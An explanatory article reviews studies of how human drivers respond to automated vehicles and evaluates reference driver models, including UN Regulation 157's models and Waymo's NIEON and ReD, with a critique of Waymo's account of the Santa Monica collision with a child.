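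A tolerance is still useful for finding large errors that an average hides. Avineri and colleagues trained a network to predict pedestrians' movements, giving extra weight to errors of more than a meter. The network's overall average error fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 m, but the number of predictions with an average error above one meter fell by 35%. Part of that improvement was to be expected, because the training penalty and the test used the same one-meter limit. The pedestrians also came from a single intersection.

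Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues describe the requirements for prediction horizons as undefined, and neither they nor Markkula and Dogar cite a standard that sets a figure for prediction accuracy. Markkula and Dogar do cite United Nations Regulation No. 157, but a comparison with its attentive human driver tests the whole vehicle, including its sensors, planner and brakes. To derive a requirement for the predictor from such a test, a designer has to decide how many of the allowed failures may come from prediction, then work out the deadline and the probability threshold for each speed at which the vehicle will drive.

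## Do people drive differently around automated vehicles?

Recorded traffic mostly shows people responding to other people. Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, extracted 7,636 lane changes from recordings made by Waymo vehicles, and 71% of them involved only human drivers. An automated vehicle's driver model, however, has to predict how people respond to the vehicle itself. If they treat it differently from a human-driven car, a model that is accurate for ordinary traffic may be wrong in the encounters where the vehicle depends on it.

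Behavioral adaptation is a change in how people drive because automated vehicles are around them. Even a modest change can matter. In the constant-drift calculation for the left-turn example, the waiting driver's probability of turning rises from 36% to 56% if her critical gap is one second shorter.

People might drive differently around an automated vehicle for three reasons. The vehicle may move differently from a human-driven car, for instance by holding a steadier speed. People may recognize it as automated. They may also hold beliefs about automated vehicles, such as that they always brake in time, but these beliefs can affect how people drive only if they recognize the vehicle as automated.

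A modeller has to handle each cause differently. If drivers respond only to the vehicle's motion, a model that receives its speed and position may already predict them correctly. If recognition matters, the model also needs an input for whether the vehicle looks automated. Drivers' beliefs about automated vehicles vary between people and change over time, so a model that depends on them can go out of date.

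### Cutting in front of a Waymo

In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) searched 25,906 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset for cut-ins, in which a driver changes lanes into the space ahead of another vehicle. They looked for cut-ins in front of the Waymo vehicle and in front of human-driven cars within 75 m of it, so both groups come from the same roads at the same times.

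| | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap on entry | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap when the vehicle behind was doing 40–65 km/h | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

The typical cut-in gap in front of a Waymo was two meters shorter, and comparing vehicles at similar speeds barely changed the difference. But the two groups overlap a great deal. If you picked one cut-in from each at random, the one in front of the Waymo would have the shorter gap about 57% of the time.

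Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated vehicles allow at least two extra meters next to other lanes, to match the shift in the median gap. But cut-ins under five meters, the most dangerous ones, were less common in front of the Waymo, so a model that shortened every human gap by two meters would predict too many of them.

They suggest that drivers may deliberately exploit a vehicle they expect to give way, or may simply feel safer in front of one that brakes smoothly. The recordings can't show which explanation is right. Alhuraish and colleagues add that Waymo vehicles keep a longer distance from the car ahead, which could by itself create the room for these cut-ins.

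Some of the measurements are also inconsistent. The reported medians imply that the car cutting in was faster than the vehicle behind, which would make the gap grow, yet Alhuraish and colleagues describe this as a higher closing speed. Elsewhere they write that in 91% of cases the Waymo was at least as fast as the car cutting in. The median minimum distance during the maneuver is 12.1 m, although the minimum can't exceed the gap on entry. The median lane change lasts 0.6 seconds, just above the shortest duration their software accepted. The two-meter difference may be real, but engineers should reproduce it before they build it into a planner.

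Chung and colleagues used the same dataset to study lane changes. They described each lane change by ten measures, including duration, sideways acceleration and speed gain, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the drivers into two groups. Lane changes in the smoother group, which they called "cooperative", took 4.6 seconds on average, compared with 3.6 seconds in the other group.

In their counts, 61% of people who changed lanes in front of a Waymo were in the smoother group, compared with 57% of those who changed lanes in front of another human driver. With 1,706 and 5,397 cases, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. It is also compatible with shorter gaps, because a driver can pull in close smoothly.

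Chung and colleagues classed drivers in the target lane as "cooperative" if they slowed down. Drivers did this in 32% of cases when a Waymo moved in ahead of them and in 25% when a human driver did. Some of these drivers may not have been cooperating, since the group slowed by an average of 5 m/s (18 km/h) and people also brake when they have just been cut off. Chung and colleagues present the work as a demonstration of a method because the dataset contains inaccuracies.

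### A car that only looked automated

A Waymo moves and looks different from other cars, so recordings of it can't separate how its movement affects other drivers from how its appearance does. Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) separated the two in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* by disguising a human-driven car as automated. On a quiet road in the Netherlands, 18 people drove their own cars and repeatedly met a Toyota Prius, which in some runs had a fake lidar on its roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on its side. The same professional driver drove the Prius in every run, at the same set speeds. When it was disguised, he held the lower part of the steering wheel so that people couldn't see his hands.

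Each participant made a practice run, then three runs with the ordinary Prius and six with the disguised one, in random order. Every run had three parts:

1. The participant waited at the roadside while the Prius approached at 40 km/h, and lowered a hand at the last moment when pulling out in front of it still seemed acceptable.
2. The participant followed the Prius for about a kilometer at 60 km/h.
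3. The Prius slowed to 40 km/h, which prompted the participant to overtake.

People accepted significantly shorter gaps in front of the disguised Prius (p = 0.001). The car approached the same way in both conditions, so its motion can't explain the difference.

Soni and colleagues also tried to change what people believed about the disguised car. Before the last three runs with it, about half the participants read that the vehicle drove very safely and predicted other road users accurately. The rest read that it couldn't always detect its surroundings. After the favorable note, the average critical gap fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds. People also left a smaller gap when they pulled back in front of the car after overtaking, 1.3 seconds compared with 1.7 seconds in runs without a note. The unfavorable note had no detectable effect, perhaps because participants could see a person in the driver's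 seat and assumed that person would step in.

The note always came late in the session, so its effect is mixed with that of practice. The group with the unfavorable note had the same practice, and its critical gap changed little, from 6.7 to 6.5 seconds, which suggests that the favorable note made some difference. But the groups had only nine and eight people.

The disguise affected people only when they were, or would be, in front of the Prius. It did not change how closely they followed, how much room they left to the side or how fast they overtook. Soni and colleagues point out that a driver behind the Prius controls the distance, while a driver who pulls out in front relies on the Prius to keep it. People seem to have expected an automated vehicle to keep that distance more reliably. That expectation also fits the shorter gaps in front of Waymo vehicles.

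The participants were all men, most had a master's degree or a doctorate, and the team had shown them how to recognize the "automated" car. They indicated their critical gap by hand, so a misjudgment had no consequences. The experiment is good evidence that appearance and belief can change behavior, but its figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect on public roads.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues had ten drivers in China follow an automated car that they could only sometimes recognize (*Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior*). When they could recognize it, drivers who trusted the technology followed it more closely than they followed a human driver, and skeptics kept further back. When they couldn't, there was no significant difference. If drivers elsewhere are split in the same way, an average can show no effect even though most people have changed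 their behavior.

Beliefs other than trust could also lead to shorter gaps. Ma and Zhang (2022), in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, ran a web experiment with 36 drivers. Aggressive and moderate drivers reported in questionnaires that they felt more anxious around automated vehicles than around human drivers and were more likely to act aggressively towards them. The experiment did not measure how they actually drove.

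### Closer following, or steadier leaders?

Researchers have studied car-following more than any other maneuver. *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2026) reviews a study of Waymo recordings in which people stayed 2.23 seconds behind automated vehicles and 2.38 seconds behind human-driven ones. Many similar studies attribute such differences to a change in the drivers, but part of the difference could arise without one.

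The Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following, shows how. It gives a driver's acceleration as

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

where v is the driver's speed, v₀ the speed the driver would like, a the maximum acceleration, δ a fixed exponent and s the actual gap. The gap that the driver wants is

s* = s₀ + T × v + v × Δv / (2√(a × b))

where s₀ is the distance kept at a standstill, T the time gap the driver tries to keep, b a comfortable braking rate and Δv the speed at which the driver is closing on the car ahead.

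A driver at 50 km/h with s₀ = 2 m, T = 1.5 s, a = 1.5 m/s² and b = 2 m/s² wants a gap of about 23 m behind a leader travelling at the same steady speed. If the leader slows a little and she is closing at 1 m/s, she wants 27 m. She can therefore stay near 23 m behind a steady leader, but she spends some of her time dropping back and some of it catching up behind one that keeps changing speed, even though her parameters are the same in both cases.

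Jiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond behavioural change*, tested explanations of this kind on recordings from Lyft's automated vehicles, which Li, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Car-following Data Based on Lyft level-5 Open Dataset*, had sorted into people following automated vehicles and people following other people. Jiao and colleagues considered three:

- The two sets of recordings may capture different driving conditions.
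- Automated leaders may vary less in how they drive.
- Automated leaders may have a different driving style, whatever their steadiness.

Comparing subsets of the data recorded in similar conditions and running simulations showed that all three explanations accounted for part of the shorter headways. The raw difference between the two kinds of following therefore doesn't measure how much drivers have changed.

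In *Analysis of the impact of automated vehicle on the car-following behavior*, Lu, Tan and Zhang similarly concluded from Waymo's data that people follow automated and human-driven vehicles by the same mechanism, although their braking was less sensitive behind automated ones. Following was steadier behind automated vehicles but no safer, and they attributed the steadiness mainly to the automated vehicles' more even speed.

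Reddy and colleagues used a simulator to try to separate the effects of other vehicles' appearance and driving style. Each of 47 drivers made four drives, in which the other vehicles looked either automated or ordinary and drove in either an automated or a human style. Vehicles driving in the automated style strictly obeyed the speed limit and kept constant gaps. After several junctions and motorway entries, the driver reached a single-lane road and followed another car through a traffic jam for about six minutes. The team then fitted the Intelligent Driver Model and a variant called IDM+ to each drive separately.

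On the final stretch, the lead car differed only in appearance. Drivers had encountered the two driving styles earlier on the route, so the experiment tests the effect of the expectations they formed there, not their response to a steadier lead car.

Drivers stopped about 1.5 m closer to a car that looked automated (p = 0.05 with one model and 0.03 with the other). The car's driving style had no significant effect. In the model with the stronger result, the 1.5 m estimate is for a car that looked automated but drove in the human style. For a car that also drove in the automated style, that model estimates almost no effect, though the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.15).

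Drivers' median preferred time gap, T, was 0.45 seconds shorter when the car ahead both looked and drove like an automated one, but the effect was not reliable in the regression. Fitting IDM+ instead of the Intelligent Driver Model to the same drives changed T by about 0.5 seconds. A modeller who takes a T estimated with one formula and uses it in another could therefore introduce an error as large as the apparent change in driver behaviour.

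Drive order mattered more than appearance. Drivers stopped two to three meters closer in their second and fourth drives than in their first. Drivers over 70 stopped about four meters farther back than those aged 25 to 45.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing data from different kinds of road. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) notes that recordings of automated vehicles at high speed often come from highways and those at low speed from cities, so differences in how people follow automated and human-driven vehicles may partly reflect the roads. Chung and colleagues cite a study that used Lyft's recordings and NGSIM, the US highway dataset. It found shorter and less variable headways behind the automated vehicles, but a comparison across two datasets can't fully separate the effect of the lead vehicle from that of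 the location.

Automated vehicles also drive differently from one another. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) compares Lyft and Waymo vehicles at junctions without traffic lights. Lyft's drove more cautiously, and human drivers often responded to them aggressively, while Waymo's drove more like people. A result from one company's fleet may not hold for another's, or for the same fleet after a software update.

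In simulator studies, people's driving also depends on how researchers program the automated vehicles. Reddy and colleagues describe one study in which the automated cars kept short gaps. As those cars' share of traffic rose from none to half to all, people's median headway fell from 2.09 to 1.70 to 1.35 seconds. In another study, the automated cars kept long gaps, and people on the main highway increased their headway from 3 to 3.5 seconds. At crowded on-ramps, however, headways fell from 2.3 to 1.3 seconds. Participants in both studies couldn't tell which cars were automated, so they may have been adjusting to the traffic around them.

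These results seem to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that drivers respond only to cars they recognize. But following a single car is different from driving in traffic where half or all of the cars behave in a new way.

Other null results come from measurements too coarse to detect a small effect. Soni and colleagues found no effect on how drivers followed, but their GPS sensors were accurate only to about four meters. At 60 km/h, a car covers four meters in 0.24 seconds, which is longer than the 0.15-second difference in the Waymo recordings.

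*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a simulator study, found that a higher share of automated trucks cut the time people spent following at short gaps from 28.5% to 18.1%. Most studies of cars report the opposite. But stable differences between drivers were larger than any effect of the experiment, so a study with 10 or 18 participants can get a different answer just by recruiting different people.

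Closer following could cause more rear-end crashes, but Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless vehicles are struck from behind 40% less often than human-driven cars. The lower rate doesn't show how closely people follow them, because steadier braking could make a short gap safer.

### What a modeller can do

Reddy and colleagues found that most traffic simulations use the same model for people following automated vehicles as for people following human-driven ones. They found only two that changed the model, and both assumed that drivers would keep further back from automated vehicles. One used gaps of 2.4 seconds instead of 1.8, and the other added up to 10 m. Neither had data to support the change, and most measurements show drivers following automated vehicles more closely.

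Engineers can try to correct for this by refitting the model on encounters with automated vehicles. This is feasible for small models because Waymo's public recordings alone contain more than 2,000 lane changes that involve a Waymo. Engineers can train a neural network on all traffic first, then continue training it on these encounters, as they would for a new city.

In the truck study, giving each driver a separate time gap improved the model, but giving each type of leader a separate time gap did not. Automated trucks changed whether people followed and how closely they chose to follow. A single correction for automated leaders would miss this, and a range of driver types would fit better. *Characterizing Human--Automated Vehicle Interactions* reports that, of the quantities it examined, the distance between the cars showed the change in behavior best, so a modeller can check a refitted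 model against that distance.

Before adding a label for automated vehicles, a modeller should find out how much of other drivers' behaviour the vehicle's motion explains. One way is to fit a model to the vehicle's speed, braking and following distance, then fit it again with the label added. If the label doesn't improve predictions on new data, the motion data is enough. If it does, the label may reflect the vehicle's appearance, drivers' beliefs about it, or some aspect of its motion that the first model didn't include.

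An experiment can settle which of these it is. A company could randomly vary the vehicle's approach within safe limits, as Zgonnikov and colleagues did in their simulator, or drive the same car with and without visible sensors, as in the Dutch test.

Refitting can also cause the same feedback loop as recalibrating a prediction set. If the vehicle leaves two extra meters for cut-ins, more drivers may cut in, and the distribution of gaps will shift again. Alhuraish and colleagues ask whether automated vehicles should vary their behavior slightly so that it is harder for drivers to exploit, provided that this doesn't weaken collision avoidance.

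A model that predicts drivers accurately today may become less accurate as people gain experience with automated vehicles, and nobody knows in which direction their behavior will change. Alhuraish and colleagues cite a game-theoretic argument that, if automated vehicles always yield, other road users will learn to always take the gap. Chung and colleagues simulated repeated lane changes and found that cooperation grew over time whatever the share of automated vehicles. But they assumed that drivers copy neighbors who are doing better, so their result depends on that assumption and is not a forecast of real traffic.

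The direct evidence covers only short periods. In the Dutch test, which lasted a few runs, people who first followed the disguised car and then accelerated past it tended to pull back in closer each time they met it (a correlation of −0.51). Those who passed it without slowing down first showed no such trend. Both lane-change studies used Waymo recordings from a dataset published in 2021, when very few Americans had ever shared a road with a driverless car.

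To detect drift, a company can compare encounters from different periods, but traffic also changes for other reasons, such as new roads, seasons and speed limits. Encounters between human drivers, recorded by the same vehicles in the same places, provide a control:

drift = (change in gaps accepted in front of automated vehicles) − (change in gaps accepted in front of human drivers)

If the first median falls by 0.6 m over a year and the second by 0.2 m, the drift is −0.4 m. The company also has to separate this drift from the effects of its own software updates, since a new version may brake earlier or leave more space. It can run the old and new versions in the same city for some time and compare how people respond to each.

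Small changes take many encounters to detect. If 20% of waiting drivers turn in front of the vehicle at a given time gap, a team needs about 1,100 such encounters in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%. A large fleet can record that many quickly in common situations. In rare situations, such as when a driver pulls out too late for the vehicle to stop, drivers' habits may change before the fleet has recorded enough cases to measure them.

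## Can a model stand in for a careful human driver?

Safety assessors can judge an automated vehicle against a reference driver, a model of a careful and competent human. They take a conflict the vehicle was in and simulate it again with the reference driver in its place, starting at the same position and speed. If the reference driver avoids the crash, the vehicle should have avoided it too. If both crash, the assessors compare the impact speeds.

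In the left-turn example, a driver pulls out one second ahead of the vehicle. The vehicle notices her within 0.3 seconds and brakes fully, but still hits her at about 22 km/h. A person who took 1.15 seconds to start braking would hit her at the full 50 km/h, so the vehicle does better. But that comparison depends on the 1.15 seconds, on when the reaction time is measured from, and on the assumption that the person was also travelling at 50 km/h. A careful driver might have seen the waiting car creep forward and slowed down.

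A recording of a conflict cannot confirm a model's prediction of what a careful human driver would have done, because the simulated driver was never there. Assessors can only check whether the model behaves like real drivers in similar conflicts and decide whether those drivers were careful enough to set the standard.

### Two models in a regulation

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, includes two reference driver models as guidance on which crashes a competent and careful driver could have prevented in three situations: the car ahead brakes, another car cuts in, or the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a slower one. *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (Olleja, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, explains how both models respond to a cut-in.

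The regulation's Performance model 1 can be called the "threshold model" because it works by thresholds. It does not respond to a car in the next lane that wanders up to 0.375 m to either side of the lane's center. At the edge of this zone, a car 1.8 m wide in a lane 3.5 m wide is still almost half a meter from the line. The model detects a cut-in once the car has left the zone and the time to collision is under two seconds. It then includes a delay of 0.4 seconds for perceiving the danger and another 0.75 seconds before braking starts. The braking builds up to 7.6 m/s² over about 0.6 seconds.

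These numbers determine which crashes count as preventable. If the model detects the cut-in with exactly two seconds to collision and the other car holds its speed, the model avoids a crash at closing speeds up to about 31 km/h. At a closing speed of 40 km/h, it hits the other car at about 19 km/h, so an assessor who relied on the model would excuse an automated vehicle that crashed in the same situation. If the other car leaves its zone with 1.15 seconds or less to collision, the model hits it without braking at all.

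Performance model 2, the "fuzzy safety model", projects both cars' paths forward and brakes if the cars would collide, however far ahead the collision is. It calculates a score from 0 to 1 for how critical the situation is and uses it to set the braking between zero and 6 m/s². When a collision is imminent, a separate score quickly raises the braking to its maximum.

### Thirty-eight near-crashes

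Neither model had been validated against real emergencies when Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) tested them in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*. They used 38 cut-ins that nearly ended in a crash, taken from SHRP2, a US study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. They extracted the vehicles' paths from the videos by hand, then replaced the real driver's braking with each model's response.

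| | Threshold model | Fuzzy safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Responds when | The other car leaves its zone with under 2 s to collision | The projected paths collide, however far ahead |
| Strongest braking | 7.6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Start of response, compared with the real drivers | 0.5 s later on average | 0.7 s earlier on average |
| Crashes in 38 events | 3 | 0 |

The threshold model crashed in three events that ordinary volunteers had escaped, so it is hard to call it competent. The fuzzy safety model avoided every crash, but often by braking when the other car had barely moved sideways. Olleja cites an earlier test on German highway recordings in which the fuzzy safety model often reacted to cars that weren't changing lanes.

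The three crashes are weaker evidence than they seem, because the sample includes only events in which the driver avoided a crash. If typical drivers escaped 95% of such events, rerunning all 38 with typical drivers would produce about two crashes. The half-second delay is stronger evidence because it is an average over all the events. Near-crashes also far outnumber crashes in studies like SHRP2, so the sample is likely to be missing few slow drivers.

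Olleja traces both faults to how the models handle urgency. The threshold model doesn't use the other car's sideways speed, so it can't respond to a swerve any sooner than its zone allows. The fuzzy safety model uses urgency to set how hard it brakes, but not when.

A manufacturer that aimed only to beat the threshold model could win approval for a vehicle that crashes where an ordinary driver would not. The fuzzy safety model could keep a safe vehicle off the road by holding it to an unrealistically cautious standard. The regulation offers the models only as guidance, but Olleja warns that the term "guidance" is unclear and that developers may treat beating the models as good enough.

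A better definition of when a lane change starts would help. In recordings of Volvo employees driving around Gothenburg, Olleja and his coauthors counted a lane change as started once the car's sideways speed reached 0.15 m/s, or once it was moving toward the line and within 5 cm of it. This definition still produces some false alarms, because cars keeping their lane also occasionally reach 0.15 m/s. Replacing fixed thresholds with evidence accumulation would also help.

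### Whose driving to copy

Designers could describe perfectly how people drive and still not know how careful the standard should be. Olleja also studied how long drivers look away from the road, using more than 6,000 hours of recordings. People who followed the car ahead at a gap of 0.7 seconds took slightly shorter glances away than people with more room. This lowered their crash risk by about 25%, but the risk was still much higher than at longer gaps. A reference driver that copied average behavior would copy this risk too, and Olleja considers observed behavior alone a problematic basis for a safety standard.

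Responsibility-sensitive safety is a set of formulas that avoids the problem by leaving out human behavior. A vehicle that follows the formulas always keeps enough distance to avoid causing a collision. But a standard like this can be overly cautious, and it does not describe what a careful person would have done.

A regulator also has to choose between one simulated driver and a population of them. One driver gives a pass or fail result for each conflict. A population that ranges from cautious to aggressive gives an estimate of how many crashes and injuries the automated vehicle would prevent, which is more informative but harder to turn into a rule.

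### Waymo's reference drivers

Waymo has developed its own reference drivers. The earlier one, NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on conflict), estimates when a sober, attentive driver would start to respond. It measures the response time from the point when events stop matching what the driver would have expected, for example when another car unexpectedly starts to leave its lane. Signs of the mismatch then add up, so the response comes sooner when the conflict develops quickly. NIEON covers only the timing of the response, so the assessor has to specify what the driver does next, such as braking.

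The newer model, the Reference Driver or ReD, simulates the whole response. Waymo developed it with Delft University of Technology, and *Nature Communications* published the work in June 2026. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. ReD is the active inference model that matched people in a simulator better than the network ADAPT did. In active inference, people act so that what they observe matches what they expect and prefer. A driver expects and prefers to make progress, stay in the lane and avoid collisions, and an event that threatens any of these is surprising.

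ReD repeats its steps every 0.2 seconds. In one simulated run, it is driving at 54 km/h, 1.5 seconds behind another car, when that car suddenly brakes hard.

1. **Perceive.** ReD doesn't receive the other car's speed. It has to infer it from looming, and it can't detect an image that grows by less than about 0.12 degrees per second. At this distance, it would miss a closing speed below roughly 0.6 m/s. It took 0.6 seconds to perceive that the car was braking.
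2. **Predict.** ReD keeps 75 guesses about what the other car is doing and projects each one six seconds ahead, with random variation. The weight of each future depends on how well it fits the car's movement and how well it fits traffic norms, such as staying in lane or giving way.
3. **Add up surprise.** ReD works out how far the expected result of its present plan falls short of the best possible result. This shortfall is the surprise, and ReD adds it to a running total. In the example, the total took another 0.6 seconds to reach the threshold.
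4. **Replan if necessary.** Below the threshold, ReD keeps its plan and extends it by one step. Above the threshold, it draws 100 new plans for steering and acceleration, keeps the best ten, and draws 100 more that resemble them. It does this for ten rounds and takes the best plan.
5. **Act.** ReD carries out the first step of the plan. Moving a foot between the pedals takes 0.2 seconds, so it began to slow 1.4 seconds after the car ahead did.

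When ReD predicts what another car will do, it gives less weight to futures in which the car breaks a norm. Otherwise it would guard against everything the car could physically do and be too cautious in ordinary traffic. Once the car starts to break a norm, however, ReD stops giving less weight to futures in which it continues to do so.

To compare plans, ReD calculates the expected free energy of each one and picks the lowest:

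expected free energy = −Σ (pragmatic value + epistemic value)

The sum covers the next 30 time steps. Pragmatic value is high when the driver expects to keep a preferred speed, stay in the lane, steer and brake gently, and stay out of danger. If a collision is unavoidable, a slower impact scores better than a faster one. Epistemic value is high when a plan is likely to give the driver useful information, such as a view past a parked truck.

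### How ReD compares with people

Schumann and colleagues compared ReD with people in three kinds of emergency. They tuned its parameters by hand on two of the three and kept the other for testing.

| Emergency | Simulated runs | Human data | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes hard | 896 | Pooled results on response times and braking strength from earlier studies | Tuning |
| An oncoming car swerves into the driver's lane, at one of three angles | 192 | 21 or 22 runs per angle in a UK driving simulator | Tuning |
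| A car turns right into the driver's path without yielding, in one of two ways | 192 | 26 first responses for each way, in a Canadian driving simulator | Unseen test |

When the car ahead braked, ReD took longer to respond if the initial gap was larger, as people do, and it braked harder when the danger was more urgent. It collided only when it started 0.5 seconds behind the other car, a gap for which there are no human data. ReD mostly braked at low speeds and swerved at high ones. Earlier studies broadly agree with this pattern but aren't detailed enough to test it.

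When an oncoming car swerved toward them at a steep angle, both ReD and people usually escaped by steering toward the opposite lane. When the angle was shallow, they usually escaped by steering toward the shoulder. At medium angles, most people crashed, and so did ReD, because the car's path was too uncertain for either side to offer a clear escape.

ReD did less well on steering timing. People steered sooner when the oncoming car's angle was shallower, but ReD didn't, and at the shallow angle it typically steered at least half a second later than people did. Schumann and colleagues suggest that at the steep angle many people mostly braked and steered only at the end, while ReD relied more on steering, but they can't fully explain the difference.

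In one version of the junction emergency, the other car waited at the stop line and set off when the driver was about four seconds away. In the second, it kept rolling and reached the line when the driver was about 1.5 seconds from the junction. Like people, ReD avoided most collisions with the car that had waited but often hit the one that didn't stop. Its typical response times were also close to theirs.

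ReD collided with the car that didn't stop slightly less often than people did. About 10% of the participants hit that car without any visible reaction, perhaps because they were distracted, and ReD doesn't simulate distraction. This makes it a less accurate model of the participants but a better stand-in for a careful driver.

ReD's response times also varied less than people's, probably because every run used the same parameters. Its fastest runs would therefore probably be slower than the fastest people, so a regulator who used those runs to set a standard stricter than the typical driver would make it too easy to meet.

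### The parts that make it crash

To find out which mechanisms matter, Schumann and colleagues removed them one at a time. Without evidence accumulation, ReD responded much faster and avoided every collision with the car that didn't stop at the junction. Removing the random variation from its predictions also eliminated all of those collisions, and removing the assumption that other drivers follow the rules had nearly the same effect.

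ReD therefore crashes where people do because it has some of their limitations. That is a success for a model of human behavior, but using ReD as a standard would require someone to decide which limitations a careful and competent driver should have.

For example, ReD evaluates a limited number of plans, to represent a person who must decide in a hurry. When Schumann and colleagues increased that number tenfold, ReD's collision rate fell from 82.3% to 51.6% in the medium-angle emergency and from 6.3% to 3.1% in the shallow-angle emergency. An automated vehicle that crashed in 60% of the medium-angle runs would therefore crash less often than ReD as published, but more often than the version that evaluates more plans.

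The human data provide little evidence about which version is right. Varying the number of plans made no statistically significant difference to how closely ReD's crashes matched people's. With only about 20 people at each angle, large differences in the model can go undetected.

### A collision in Santa Monica

In January 2026, Waymo used a reference driver to defend its vehicle's performance in a real collision. An empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 in the morning. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign, went around its front and crossed quickly between it and a Chevrolet Suburban. She had minor injuries.

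Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) compares the car with a "fully attentive human driver" in the same situation.

| | Speed | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo car before braking | 17 mph (27 km/h) | The NTSB gives the same figure |
| Waymo car at impact | Under 6 mph (10 km/h) | Only Waymo gives this figure; the NTSB confirms that the car braked |
| Simulated human at impact | About 14 mph (23 km/h) | Waymo named neither the model nor its inputs |

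If the car and the simulated driver both brake at 8 m/s², the driver starting to brake 0.26 seconds after the car would account for the whole difference between hitting the child at 14 mph and at 6 mph. If the driver started 0.1 seconds earlier, the impact speed would fall from 14 mph to about 12 mph. The result depends heavily on when the child becomes visible in Waymo's model and how long the simulated driver takes to respond, and Waymo published neither number.

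Waymo described the model as peer-reviewed. It may have been NIEON, which fits the description of an attentive driver and had already been published in a journal. ReD's journal paper came five months later, and ReD as published isn't suited to this case. Its limits on perception apply to objects moving toward the driver, and Schumann and colleagues write that it needs more variables to handle people who step into the road from the side.

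The comparison also assumes that the human would have been driving at 17 mph. The site was in a 25-mph zone, about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of a 15-mph school zone. If the child appeared at the same distance and the driver took one second to start braking, someone driving at 15 mph would hit her at about 8 mph, and someone driving at 13 mph would stop before reaching her. So a person with ordinary reactions who had slowed from 17 to 13 mph would have done better than the Waymo car.

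In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety expert and emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of the school drop-off, or taken another route, and so would not have needed an emergency stop. He pointed out that young drivers react faster than old ones but have much worse safety records. His *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* makes the same argument against companies that call a crash unavoidable.

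NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car showed appropriate caution. It mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA can't answer that question with a model that only estimates response time, because such a model takes the approach speed as given.

It is unclear whether the SUV that hid the child was double-parked, as NHTSA says, or in a line of cars waiting at a stop sign, as the NTSB says. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, asked Waymo to share its video, including footage of what the child did before she emerged. Without that footage, outsiders can't tell how much warning a careful driver would have had.

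Waymo writes that ReD can also show how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids conflicts. An earlier model in the same framework adjusted its driving around obstructed views. But in ReD's three main tests, another vehicle creates an emergency, and ReD's preferred speed is its starting speed. If an assessor put ReD in the automated vehicle's place with that setting, the preferred speed would be whatever speed the vehicle was already going. To judge the vehicle's caution, the assessor would have to choose the preferred speed separately or start the simulation much earlier.

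### Objections to ReD as a standard

The detailed human comparisons come from two driving simulators, where participants may expect something to happen. In the Canadian study, people's responses changed after their first emergency, so Schumann and colleagues used only each person's first response, which left 26 per version. If 13 of 26 people crash, the true crash rate could be from about 30% to 70%.

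Researchers can't stage such emergencies with real cars, so they have to rely partly on simulators. The data on how hard people brake behind another car do come from real driving, in the United States and Africa. But each of ReD's tests involved only one other vehicle, which did not react to ReD. ReD may also work poorly in countries with different traffic rules and habits. For example, its tests include a right turn on a red light, which North American rules allow after yielding.

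Waymo calls ReD a model of a careful and competent driver, but there is no evidence that the participants in the experiments were unusually careful. ReD is closer to a typical participant who never gets distracted. That is a reasonable standard, and higher than the average driver meets, but a regulator might want a stricter one.

Another objection is that Schumann and colleagues set half of the 26 main parameters by hand, usually after trying only three or four values for each, which they admit would be impractical on a larger scale. Most of these parameters had little effect. The two that mattered most were how fast surprise builds up and how heavily ReD penalizes a collision. The same settings also worked at the junction that the team had not used for tuning, which would be unlikely if the settings only fitted the quirks of the other two emergencies.

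Settings that hardly affect the match with human data can still contain value judgments. ReD assigns a penalty of 15,000 to leaving the road, 10,000 to a collision at 36 km/h, and 1,000 to driving on a lane line, so it treats leaving the road as worse than a collision at that speed. The team chose these numbers to reproduce what people do. If a standard used them, they would also help determine which maneuver counts as careful, and a regulator should decide that openly.

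The most serious objection is that Waymo is helping to set the standard for judging its own vehicles. Four of the paper's seven authors work at the company, which uses ReD to assess how well its vehicles avoid crashes. A reference driver that responds a little late makes Waymo's vehicles look better in every comparison, and the Santa Monica figures show how much a fraction of a second can matter.

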